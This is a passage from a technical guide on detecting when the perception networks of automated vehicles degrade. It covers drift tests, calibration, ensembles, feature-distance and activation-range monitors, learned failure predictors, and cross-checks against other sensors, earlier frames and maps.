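| 20% | 0.10 | 0.940 | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.920 | Yes | Yes |

No two months of driving are exactly alike, so with enough images a statistical test will nearly always find a difference. A large fleet will therefore trigger an alarm even when recall has fallen by only 0.001. The team should look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

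A classifier can give an easily understood measure of how much the data have changed. The team trains it to tell reference images from recent ones, then tests it on unseen images, half from each set. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to records of traffic situations from road tests. If the best possible classifier has accuracy *a*, then 2 × (*a* − 0.5) is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A real classifier gives a lower bound on this distance.

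In one simulation, the KS test gave a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁶, but the classifier was right only 53.1% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.06 between the distributions. In another simulation, with a much larger difference, the classifier's accuracy was 64.9%. The classifier test's p-value was 0.012 in both simulations, so only its accuracy showed which difference was larger.

Even a large difference can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and evaluated it on the opposite range. Statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. They suggest using a second classifier to tell new images from old, labelling the images it most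 confidently identifies as new, and checking whether the monitored network gets them wrong. This takes few labels and shows whether the change is harmful, but it doesn't give the fleet's recall because the images are not a random sample.

Correlated frames cause a different kind of false alarm, because both the KS formula and the shuffling assume independent images. Suppose 100,000 frames come from 500 drives of 200 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, so the frames carry roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The critical distance should then be about 0.06, ten times the value from the formula. The team can avoid the problem by shuffling whole drives between the two sets instead of individual frames.

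### Small changes that cause a large loss

The test can also miss a harmful change, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. A pedestrian 40 pixels high and 16 wide covers 0.03% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image. If stronger noise removal blurs the pedestrian into the background, a feature computed from the whole image may hardly change.

Rare situations are also hard to detect. If a change affects 1% of the images, D cannot rise by more than 0.01, however different those images are. A test with 1,000 images in each sample would almost certainly miss the change.

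A shift can be small by every measure in this section and still explain the whole loss in the running example. Suppose that 3% of pedestrians now belong to a new kind that the detector always misses, while it still finds 95% of the others. Overall recall falls to 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.92. The total variation distance between the old and new pedestrians is only 0.03, so even the best possible classifier would correctly identify whether a pedestrian came from the old or new data just 51.5% of the time.

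The team can make such changes easier to see by testing each slice separately or by computing features for parts of the image. Image crops around the detector's boxes are convenient, but they leave out the pedestrians it misses. Crops of mapped pedestrian crossings include those pedestrians. Lu and colleagues search for local differences automatically. They average the classifier's output over each traffic situation's nearest neighbours and look for groups where the average is clearly above or below 0.5. An engineer can then look at those situations instead of a random selection.

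### Comparing the same season and place

Many harmless alarms come from comparing July with December, or one city with another. The team can reduce them by grouping images by month, hour and road section, comparing recent images only with reference images from the same group, and averaging the differences over the groups. This matching hides the effect of longer nights, so the team still needs the log of conditions to see that more driving now happens in the dark.

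Weather and traffic differ even between two Junes on the same road. If the team has reference data from several years, it can measure how much one June usually differs from another, and investigate only when the latest June differs by clearly more than that. Two or three earlier years give only a rough idea of the normal range. Setting an alarm limit for repeated tests is a separate problem.

Matching requires reference images for each group. If the fleet enters a new city, or the reference set covers only spring and summer, some recent images will have no match. The team should report the share of unmatched images separately, since leaving them out would remove the most unfamiliar driving from the test. In a new city, the team can begin with a labelled audit and use the audited recordings as the reference for later months.

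## Reading failure signs from the network's outputs and internal activity

Tests on pooled data need hundreds of images, so they cannot show that a car's detector is failing on the current frame. An on-vehicle monitor has to score each frame as it arrives. It can do this with little extra computation by using the detector's outputs and intermediate values, which the detector computes anyway.

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (2024), in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, sort monitors of perception networks into four categories:

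- Confidence monitors use the network's own confidence or uncertainty.
- Performance monitors estimate a metric such as mAP, or whether it has dropped.
- Inconsistency monitors look for disagreement, for example between two sensors.
- Past-experience monitors compare the current situation with stored records. One of them let a robot drive itself only where its pedestrian detector had worked well on earlier visits.

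The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) classifies monitors of activation ranges as inconsistency monitors, whereas Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman put them in the past-experience category.

### Confidence and entropy

For each candidate object, a typical classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

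p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is 1 by default. With logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.94. The maximum class probability, here 0.94, is the simplest measure of confidence.

Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose two detections both have a probability of 0.7 for pedestrian. If the remaining 0.3 all goes to cyclist, the entropy is 0.61. If it splits evenly between cyclist and background, the entropy is 0.82. The second detection is more worrying because there may be nobody there.

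A monitor can flag detections with low confidence or high entropy. This works only if wrong detections tend to have lower confidence than correct ones.

### Why calibration fails under a shift

Temperature scaling is a common way to calibrate a network after training. Engineers choose the temperature T that makes the confidences match the share of correct answers on validation data. In the example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the order of the classes. The network is then well calibrated if 74% of such detections are correct. Because T is fixed, the confidence stays at 0.74 even if only half of them are correct in fog.

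Softmax also compares only the classes in the training set, so an object that looks much more like a pedestrian than a cyclist gets a high probability of being a pedestrian, even if it does not look much like either.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low under mild distortion but rose significantly under stronger distortion. In a separate test, networks trained on digits gave confident answers for images of letters with most of the methods.

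In weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, current detectors differed widely in calibration. The expected calibration error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.438 on clear days to 0.579 at night. Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.202 to 0.284 in rain. All three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.022, even at night.

A detector can have an error that low and still be badly overconfident about the boxes the car acts on. Suppose it outputs 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, of which 60% are correct. The calibration error is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, although the confidence of the second group is 0.2 too high. A team should therefore measure calibration on the boxes above the operating threshold.

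According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector in unfamiliar conditions can become overconfident or underconfident, and the error can vary with object class, object size and region. The paper adds that recalibration is difficult without labels from the new conditions. An audit sample supplies those labels, but recalibration does not restore the lost performance. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic fog in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

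### Ensembles and dropout sampling

A single network can be confidently wrong. An ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On familiar inputs they usually agree. On unfamiliar inputs they often differ, because nothing in training forced them to give the same answer. The disagreement is

entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy of the individual networks

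Suppose five networks each give a probability of 0.6 that an object is a pedestrian. Their average is 0.6 and their disagreement is zero, so the image itself may be ambiguous. If three networks instead give 0.98 and two give 0.03, the average is still 0.6, but the disagreement is 0.56 and the answer depends on the random start of training.

Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with one network. The software runs the same input through the network several times, each time switching off a random share of the neurons, the network's basic computing units. The spread of the results is the measure of uncertainty.

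In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated under strong distortion, though five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network did not help.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation and weight memory of one. If one pass takes 30 ms, five passes in sequence take 150 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 m. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more hardware and power. Dropout sampling needs no extra memory for weights, and it takes less computation if only the last layers use dropout. If the earlier layers take 25 of the 30 ms, the software runs them once and repeats only the rest, so five samples take 50 ms. A fleet monitor can avoid the time limit by running an ensemble on uploaded clips overnight.

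### Distance from familiar features

Unfamiliar inputs may also produce unusual values inside the network. Kimin Lee and colleagues published a widely used way to measure this in 2018. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class:

1. Run the training data through the frozen network and store the feature vector *f* of each object from a chosen layer.
2. For each class *c*, calculate the mean vector μ_c.
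3. Calculate one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around their class means and how they vary together.
4. For a new object, calculate its Mahalanobis distance from each class and keep the smallest one.

D_c(f) = √[(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)]

Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for which features usually rise and fall together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because one feature is very rarely high when the other is low. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of familiar objects lie within 2.4, so a monitor with that limit would accept the first point and flag the second.

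The calculation takes little compute, but a network can still get an unusual input right. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested three related monitors that score how unusual a detector's features are. The monitors had to separate images in which the detector YOLOv8 had missed a person from images in which it had found everyone. The paper measured this by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random failure a higher score than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the everyday photographs of COCO, the monitors' AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.54, so most of the misses there were evidently in ordinary pictures. On paintings, sketches, bad weather and other unusual images, they were between 0.52 and 0.69.

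### Activation ranges recorded in training

*Outside the Box* (2019) describes a simpler record of what was normal in training. The engineer chooses a layer and runs the labelled training data through the network. For each class, the software collects the layer's values on the inputs that the network classified correctly. It then groups similar inputs and stores each neuron's lowest and highest values in each group. Each group's ranges form a box in feature space. In service, when the network classifies an object as, say, a pedestrian, the monitor checks whether the object's values fall inside one of the pedestrian boxes and raises a warning if they don't.

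*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also considers more complicated shapes but uses boxes, partly because they need little memory to store and little computation to check. A box for 500 neurons requires storing 1,000 numbers and making at most 1,000 comparisons.

However, a box ignores correlations between features. If both features in the earlier example ranged from −3 to 3 in training, the point (2, −2) lies well inside the box even though it is very unusual. Dividing the training data into more groups gives smaller boxes and reduces the problem.

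Boxes can also reject familiar objects. If a neuron's range comes from 10,000 pedestrians, a new pedestrian from the same distribution has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of falling outside it. With 500 neurons, the chance of falling outside at least one range can reach 10%. An engineer can widen the ranges, but the monitor then accepts more unusual inputs.

### A missed pedestrian has no confidence score

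All these methods can examine a box the detector has drawn. When the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box, so there is no confidence, entropy or set of object features to check. The remaining boxes in the frame may all be correct and have high confidence. The detector whose recall fell from 0.95 to 0.92 misses 30 more pedestrians per 1,000, and a check on boxes leaves out all of these additional misses.

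Confidence can even be higher when a network misses objects. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used the highest confidence in each lidar frame as a simple baseline, treating low values as a sign of missed objects. The baseline's AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that one of them gets a very high score.

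When the network misses a pedestrian, some evidence of the person may remain among the candidate boxes that the software discards. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, she disappears from the output but stays in the list of candidates. A fleet monitor can count the candidates just below the threshold, and a rising number per frame would be a reason to investigate. A single candidate is weak evidence because many of them are shadows and posts.

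An ensemble can reveal a missed pedestrian if at least one of its networks detects them. If five detectors each had a recall of 0.92 and their misses were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian about 3 times in a million. But the detectors learned from the same recordings, so they will often miss the same people.

If she left no candidate at all, the monitor has to use features of the whole frame, or information from outside the detector.

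| Method | Survey category | Can it notice a missed pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or entropy of a detection | Confidence | No |
| Candidates below the threshold | Confidence | If she left a weak candidate |
| Ensemble or dropout sampling | Confidence | If at least one pass detects her |
| Mahalanobis distance | Confidence | Only with features of the whole frame, and if the frame is unusual |
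| Activation ranges | Past experience | Only with features of the whole frame, and if the frame is unusual |
| Second network trained on the detector's failures | Performance | If similar misses occurred in its training data |
| Comparison with other sensors or earlier frames | Inconsistency | If she appears in them |

### Predicting low mAP for each frame

A second network can learn which frames the detector handles badly. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2021) built such a monitor for a frozen Faster R-CNN that detects people and cars.

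Its input comes from the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that turns the image into features. This layer outputs maps called channels, each responding to a certain kind of pattern in the image. For each channel, the software calculates the mean, maximum and standard deviation over the whole image. The larger of the two backbones has 2,048 channels, which gives an input of 6,144 numbers.

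The monitor predicts whether a frame's mAP is low, not the mAP value itself. The researchers calculated the detector's mAP for each frame and labelled the frame a failure if the value was below a limit. They set the limit so that a chosen percentage of frames counted as failures.

They trained the detector on 60% of the images, the monitor on the detector's results for another 20%, and tested both on the rest. The separate 20% matters because a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images. They used KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, and the larger BDD100K. These are the AUROC values for the larger backbone:

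| Both trained on | Tested on | Detector's mAP | AUROC, mean confidence | AUROC, learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.846 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.499 | 0.665 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.182 | 0.710 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.259 | 0.566 | 0.587 |

The learned monitor beat mean confidence in every case, though only slightly in the last row. When tested on the same dataset, it flagged 52% to 66% of the frames with low mAP, depending on the dataset and backbone.

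The learned monitor's success on KITTI may come partly from a simple cue, the number of boxes with a confidence above 0.5. A baseline that used only this count had an AUROC of 0.110, and reversing its rule gives 0.890, which is better than the monitor's 0.846. On BDD100K the reversed count would reach only 0.637, so there the monitor must have learned more than this cue.

### Predicting missed objects directly

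Low mAP is a poor training target for a monitor meant to catch missed pedestrians. Suppose a frame contains several cars and five pedestrians, and the detector finds all the cars and four of the pedestrians, with no false detections. Average precision is 1.0 for cars and about 0.8 for pedestrians, so the frame's mAP is 0.9. A monitor trained to flag frames with mAP below 0.5 learns to treat this frame as a success, even if the missed pedestrian is directly in front of the vehicle.

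In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) label a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object. Their monitor uses features from four layers of the backbone and learns a weight for each layer. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, its AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.793 for a monitor that used only the last layer and 0.735 for one that used confidence scores. On the more varied BDD100K, the values were 0.716, 0.697 and 0.701, so the four-layer monitor was only slightly better than the one that used confidence scores.

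The new label also has a weakness, because crowded frames usually contain a miss. If misses are independent, a detector with a recall of 0.95 misses at least one of 20 pedestrians in 64% of frames, and this rises to 81% if recall falls to 0.92. A monitor can therefore score well by recognising crowds, even if it can't tell whether the detector is working worse than usual.

Zimmermann and colleagues restrict the label to missed persons and compare the internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. Their monitor converts both sets of features into short vectors and learns to make the angle between them small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone.

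The monitor then rejects images with a large angle. With a threshold set to reject 5% of the COCO images in which the detector had found everyone, recall among the accepted images was 84.5%, compared with 64.3% over all images. The three monitors of unusual features raised it to only 65.1–65.5%, which fits their near-random AUROC. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because only it was trained on labelled failures. Its main drawback in a car is that DINO must run as well as the detector, and the researchers did not measure the extra delay.

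### TRIM: using earlier lidar frames

Missed detections often develop over several frames, for instance as a pedestrian walks behind a parked car. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore designed their monitor to use a short history of frames. It is applied to a frozen CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in lidar data.

For each frame, the software calculates five statistics for every channel of two early blocks of the backbone: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 1,920 numbers. A small network takes the numbers from the current frame and the three before it, covering 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the detector is missing something in the current frame.

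The label covers road users up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side of the car's centre line. A frame counts as an error if any of them has no detection of the right class within 3 m. This definition is lenient because it accepts detections with a confidence as low as 0.1. A real car might discard these, so it may miss more road users than the labels show.

Yatbaz and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of 20-second drives. They trained on 560 drives, tuned the settings on 140 and tested on another 150. The test drives contain 6,019 frames, 15% of which are errors. The last column shows the share of good frames each monitor flags when it is set to catch 95% of the errors.

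| Monitor | AUROC | Good frames flagged at 95% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence in the frame | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Learned monitor, current frame only | 0.686 | 82% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Using earlier frames improved AUROC by only 0.018. The gain is larger than the variation between repeated training runs (about 0.003), but that variation does not measure how much the result would change with other drives, and 150 drives is a small sample.

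TRIM's error rates are far higher than a car would need. Even when it is set to catch only 80% of the errors, it flags half of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as an additional signal rather than a standalone alarm. It does run quickly, taking less than 1 ms to compute the statistics on a GPU and 0.16 ms to run the small network on a CPU.

They also trained a version to predict errors in advance, using the statistics from three layers. Its AUROC was 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead, about the same as for the current frame (0.692). It may only be detecting current errors that persist, since a detector that misses a pedestrian now will probably still miss them half a second later.

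### Does the monitor fail under the same shift?

A learned monitor is itself a network trained on old recordings, and it usually depends on features from the detector it monitors. If noise removal in a new camera erases a distant pedestrian before the image reaches the detector, both networks will miss the pedestrian.

Some evidence supports this worry. When Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and the monitor on BDD100K and tested them on KITTI, the detector's mAP was 0.259, compared with 0.499 on BDD100K. The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.587, so it was close to chance on the dataset where the detector did worse. With the smaller backbone, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.696.

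By contrast, when the detector and monitor were both trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, the detector's mAP fell by half, but the monitor's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.825. Perhaps a detector trained on a few sunny German streets makes errors at night and in rain that are easy for the monitor to recognise.

Rahman and colleagues also trained monitors on features from separate networks that had learned to classify everyday objects or places, but this did not solve the problem. In the test from BDD100K to KITTI with the larger backbone, these monitors had AUROC values of 0.483 and 0.493. Although the features were independent of the detector, the monitors had still learned to recognize failures from BDD100K alone.

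The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues combines the two kinds of features and partly withstood the shift. Its AUROC fell from 0.929 on COCO to an average of 0.803 on the unusual images, still well above the 0.689 of the best monitor of unusual features. Rejecting the flagged images reduced the share of missed people by 57% on COCO, but by only 16% on images of rain, snow and fog, where recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

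Averaged over the six types of unusual image, recall was 34.2% among the images that the monitor accepted as safe, so the detector missed about two thirds of the people in them. These results do not bear out the paper's argument that unfamiliar inputs should trigger a warning by default, since two unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall for both familiar and new types of image, but its results support this only for COCO.

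The absence of an alarm from the monitor is therefore weak evidence that the network is working when conditions have changed. A team can add a check on the monitor's inputs, for instance by calculating the Mahalanobis distance of each frame's features from those of the frames used to train the monitor. If the distance is large, the car should treat the monitor's result as unknown rather than as a sign that the network is working. This check would catch dense fog more easily than a failure to detect one distant pedestrian.

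## Checking the network against other sensors, earlier frames and maps

A monitor trained on a detector's past failures can fail along with the detector when conditions change. Another kind of monitor checks whether the detector's output contradicts a second source, such as another sensor, other frames, a map or a second network. If the lidar returns points from a person-sized object on a crossing and the camera network detects nothing there, at least one of the two is probably wrong. This check needs no labels or examples of past failures, but it can't detect an error when both sources make the same mistake.

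### Another sensor

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) proposed writing such checks as short functions called model assertions. Each assertion takes the inputs and outputs of one or more networks and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found nothing wrong. Their contacts at a company developing automated vehicles had noticed that its lidar and camera networks sometimes disagreed. The assertion for this case projects the lidar network's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no box from the camera network. It took 28 lines of code, including helper functions.

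The count covers objects that the camera network missed or the lidar network falsely detected. Finding objects that the lidar network missed also requires the reverse check. Both checks must leave out areas that only one sensor can see, because a lidar on the roof may detect a pedestrian behind a parked car that blocks the camera's view.

Kang and colleagues tested the assertion on vehicles in nuScenes and inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms. A network had made an error in 49 of them. The inspection didn't measure how many errors the assertion missed. On video from a street camera, other assertions found wrong boxes with confidence as high as the 94th percentile of all boxes. A monitor that flags low-confidence boxes would have accepted these.

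### Working out which sensor is wrong

A failed check between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but with a third sensor, the pattern of failed checks can help identify it. The table compares networks for a camera, a lidar and a radar that all cover the same crossing.

| What has happened | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network misses a pedestrian | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
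| Lidar network misses a pedestrian | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar reports a pedestrian who is not there | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar networks both miss a pedestrian | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The last two rows are identical. If the camera and lidar networks both miss a person whom the radar detects, a majority vote rejects the radar detection, even though it is correct.

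*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) borrows the concept of κ-diagnosability from research on computers whose processors test one another. A set of checks is κ-diagnosable if it correctly identifies the faults whenever there are at most κ of them. The three checks in the table can identify any single fault but can mistake two faults for a different single fault, so they are 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

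Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extended this work and applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. They compared four lists of objects, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that merges them. For each of the six pairs of lists, one check compared the number of objects, one their positions and one their classes. How many simultaneous faults these 18 checks are guaranteed to identify depends on their reliability:

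- five, if a check fails whenever anything it covers is wrong
- three, if a check may also pass when everything it covers is wrong, as when two networks miss the same pedestrian
- none, if a check may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong

Since real checks also raise false alarms, the researchers tried a probabilistic version. It learns from labelled simulations how often each check detects a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, then calculates the most probable set of faults. It gave the correct status for 93.3% of the possible faults, compared with 84.9% for a simple rule that marks every source in a failed check as faulty. High percentages are easy to reach because most possible faults are absent at any given moment, and the probabilistic version found only about two thirds of the actual faults. The simple rule was better at detecting whether anything was wrong (89.1% compared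 with 76.7%), which may be enough for a car that only has to slow down.

The learned probabilities can also become outdated. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes the radar reports 5 pedestrians who are not there, and the camera and lidar networks both miss 1 real pedestrian whom the radar detects. When only the radar reports someone, a false detection is five times as likely as a real pedestrian. If fog makes both networks miss such pedestrians ten times as often, a real pedestrian becomes twice as likely as a false detection, but the monitor still uses the old probabilities and classifies the report as a radar error.

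In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera network did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds of braking to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres the monitor reported no fault because the camera and lidar networks both missed the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest fixing this with a rule that an object outside a sensor's view is unlikely to have disappeared.

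### Earlier and later frames

A detector's output is also inconsistent if it finds a pedestrian, loses her for three frames and finds her again. Kang and colleagues check for this with a rule that allows each object at most one appearance or disappearance within T seconds. With T set to one second, a pedestrian may walk into view, but she may not appear, disappear and reappear within that second. Unlike this rule, which specifies directly what should not happen, TRIM learns from earlier frames which internal patterns accompany missed objects.

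For the pedestrian detector in the running example, an engineer could write the following rule:

1. After the detector has found a pedestrian in three consecutive frames, predict her position in each new frame from her speed.
2. If no detection lies within 0.5 m of the prediction, start a gap, unless a nearer object hides that position.
3. If a detection matches the prediction again after at most five frames, record one miss for every frame in the gap.

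In this invented sequence, the camera records 10 frames per second and a pedestrian walks towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s. Each position is her distance from the centre of the path.

| Frame | Predicted position | Detected position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 3.0 m | |
| 2 | | 2.9 m | |
| 3 | | 2.7 m | Prediction starts |
| 4 | 2.6 m | None | Gap of one frame |
| 5 | 2.4 m | None | Gap of two frames |
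| 6 | 2.3 m | None | Gap of three frames |
| 7 | 2.2 m | 2.1 m | Match; three misses recorded |
| 8 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | Match |

The rule confirms the misses only in frame 7, 0.3 seconds after the first miss. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 m in that time. It can react sooner if its software assumes during the gap that the pedestrian is still at the predicted position. The software can also check the lidar data. If there is a person-sized group of lidar points 2.6 m from the path in frame 4, the software can detect the contradiction in that frame.

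The rule cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector never finds, because the prediction never starts. It also ignores a pedestrian who is not detected again, since she may have walked into a shop. The rule needs a high frame rate. Kang and colleagues left their version out of the nuScenes test because the data had only two frames per second. At that rate, a pedestrian missed for three frames walks 2.8 m between the last detection and the next, and may have turned round.

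Of the flicker alarms inspected on the street video, 96% were real detector errors. The rest came from mistakes in matching objects between frames. The researchers also used the rule to create training labels, filling each gap with a box inferred from the neighbouring frames. Retraining on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the rule, raised the detector's mAP on this video from 34.4% to 49.9%. The original detector had been trained on still photographs, so it had a lot of room to improve on video.

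### Rules that compare images with examples

The flicker rule needs boxes, but the rules in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) apply to whole images. A pretrained network turns the current image and some reference images into feature vectors (embeddings). A condition holds if the current vector lies within a distance ε of a reference vector, and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine conditions over time. For example, an engineer with a few images taken through a muddy lens could require that the current image never resemble them, without training a separate mud detector.

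In one of the paper's examples, a robot's view must always resemble reference images in which the robot has not grasped an object. The distances in four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold ε is 0.409. Only the fourth frame, in which the robot has grasped the object, violates the rule.

Engineers can choose ε with a method called conformal prediction. In each of *n* calibration recordings, they find the largest distance at which the condition really held. They then sort these values and take the one at position

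k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the accepted share of failures. With 99 recordings and α = 0.05, ε is the 95th smallest value. In at least 95% of new recordings, the monitor should then recognise the condition every time it holds. The guarantee requires the new recordings to come from the same distribution as the calibration recordings, so it no longer applies after a distribution shift.

In tests with a simulated car-like robot, this choice of ε gave a recall of 0.93 for reaching a goal, up from 0.83 with a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall. Precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79. The other tests used robot arms, and none used road vehicles. The method seems poorly suited to finding a missed pedestrian, because one distant person may hardly change the embedding of a whole image. Kapoor and colleagues note that the method depends on how well the network separates the relevant concepts.

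### Maps and known geometry

A map provides labels for fixed objects. If a car passes 1,000 mapped crossings and its network detects 950, the team can estimate recall for crossings without any annotation. The estimate may be too low, because some of the other 50 crossings may no longer exist. Maps don't contain pedestrians, so this method can't detect missed ones.

Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, used recordings from automated vehicles in six US cities to study how often lanes and crossings change permanently. They divided the maps into 30 × 30 m squares. Over five months, about 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

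They then trained networks to detect outdated maps by comparing them with camera images. Because real changes are rare, they created training examples by altering correct maps, for instance by deleting a crossing. Their best network had a mean accuracy of 84% on artificial changes but only 73% on real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 72% of the views with a real change and 74% of those without one.

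Lambert and Hays consider this too inaccurate for use in a car. Changes are so rare that nearly all of the network's alarms would be false. They estimate that about 5.5 of every 100,000 squares a car meets have changed. At the accuracy above, the network would find 4 of these and wrongly flag about 26,000 unchanged squares. Newer networks may do better, but they would need a far lower false alarm rate.

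A fleet can combine many passes. Suppose 30 cars pass each square, and the team treats a square as changed if at least 15 cars flag it. If the errors were independent, then out of 1,000 squares the team would find practically all 7 changed ones and wrongly flag about 4 others. But faded paint at one crossing can confuse the network on every pass, so there would be more false alarms.

Known geometry can serve as a check even without a map. The half-degree camera tilt described earlier, which changed a pedestrian's calculated distance from 40 m to 32 m or 52 m, would also change her calculated height from 1.75 m to 1.4 m or 2.3 m. A single height of 1.4 m could belong to a child, but if one car's average height for hundreds of pedestrians shifts, its camera has probably moved. A detected pedestrian who appears to stand three metres above the road is probably a picture on a billboard.

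### A second, differently built network

To avoid shared blind spots, the two networks should differ in design and training data, and preferably use different sensors.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose running several such networks and accepting an object only if a majority confirms it. The monitor compares objects only inside a zone around the car, whose size and shape depend on speed, braking distance and steering angle. This avoids alarms about distant objects that don't affect the car. A disagreement raises a safety flag, and the software excludes the inconsistent network. But if two of three networks miss a pedestrian, the software would exclude the one that detected her, so the car should still react to the flag.

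A separate monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car is meant to switch to a simpler fallback that uses no neural networks. The fallback groups lidar points that are close together and fits a basic shape to each group, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

The researchers tried both monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. They had only a camera network and a lidar network, so a majority vote could not settle a disagreement. In one test, they put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera network reported a truck and the lidar network reported no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop.

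In the other test, a person lay on the ground, and the second monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar. After retraining with the recording, the perception network recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. The researchers repeated the same scene, so this does not show that the network would recognise other people lying on a road. The evaluation was qualitative, with no detection or false alarm rates, and did not test the switch to the fallback.

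### Counting contradictions across the fleet

A single contradiction may be a false alarm, but a rising rate across the fleet can indicate degradation. For a detector that uses only the camera, in cars that also have a lidar, the team can calculate

contradiction rate = pedestrians found only by the lidar network / all pedestrians found by the lidar network

Suppose that both networks had a recall of 0.95 at release and that their misses were independent. The camera network then had no match for 5% of the lidar network's correct detections. If the camera network's recall falls to 0.92 and the misses remain independent, this rate rises to 8%. False detections by the lidar network also raise the measured rate, so the change since release is more informative than the rate itself.

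The team should also calculate the reverse rate, the share of pedestrians detected by the camera network that the lidar network did not find. This rate rises if dirt covers the lidar. In a car without lidar, the team can instead count the misses that the flicker rule records per 1,000 frames in which the rule predicts a pedestrian's position. The team should compare the same slices, as with other fleet measures.

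Where the contradictions occur can help to locate the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One car, at many places | Dirt, damage or lost sensor calibration in that car |
| Many cars, at one place | An outdated map or a local change, such as fresh asphalt |
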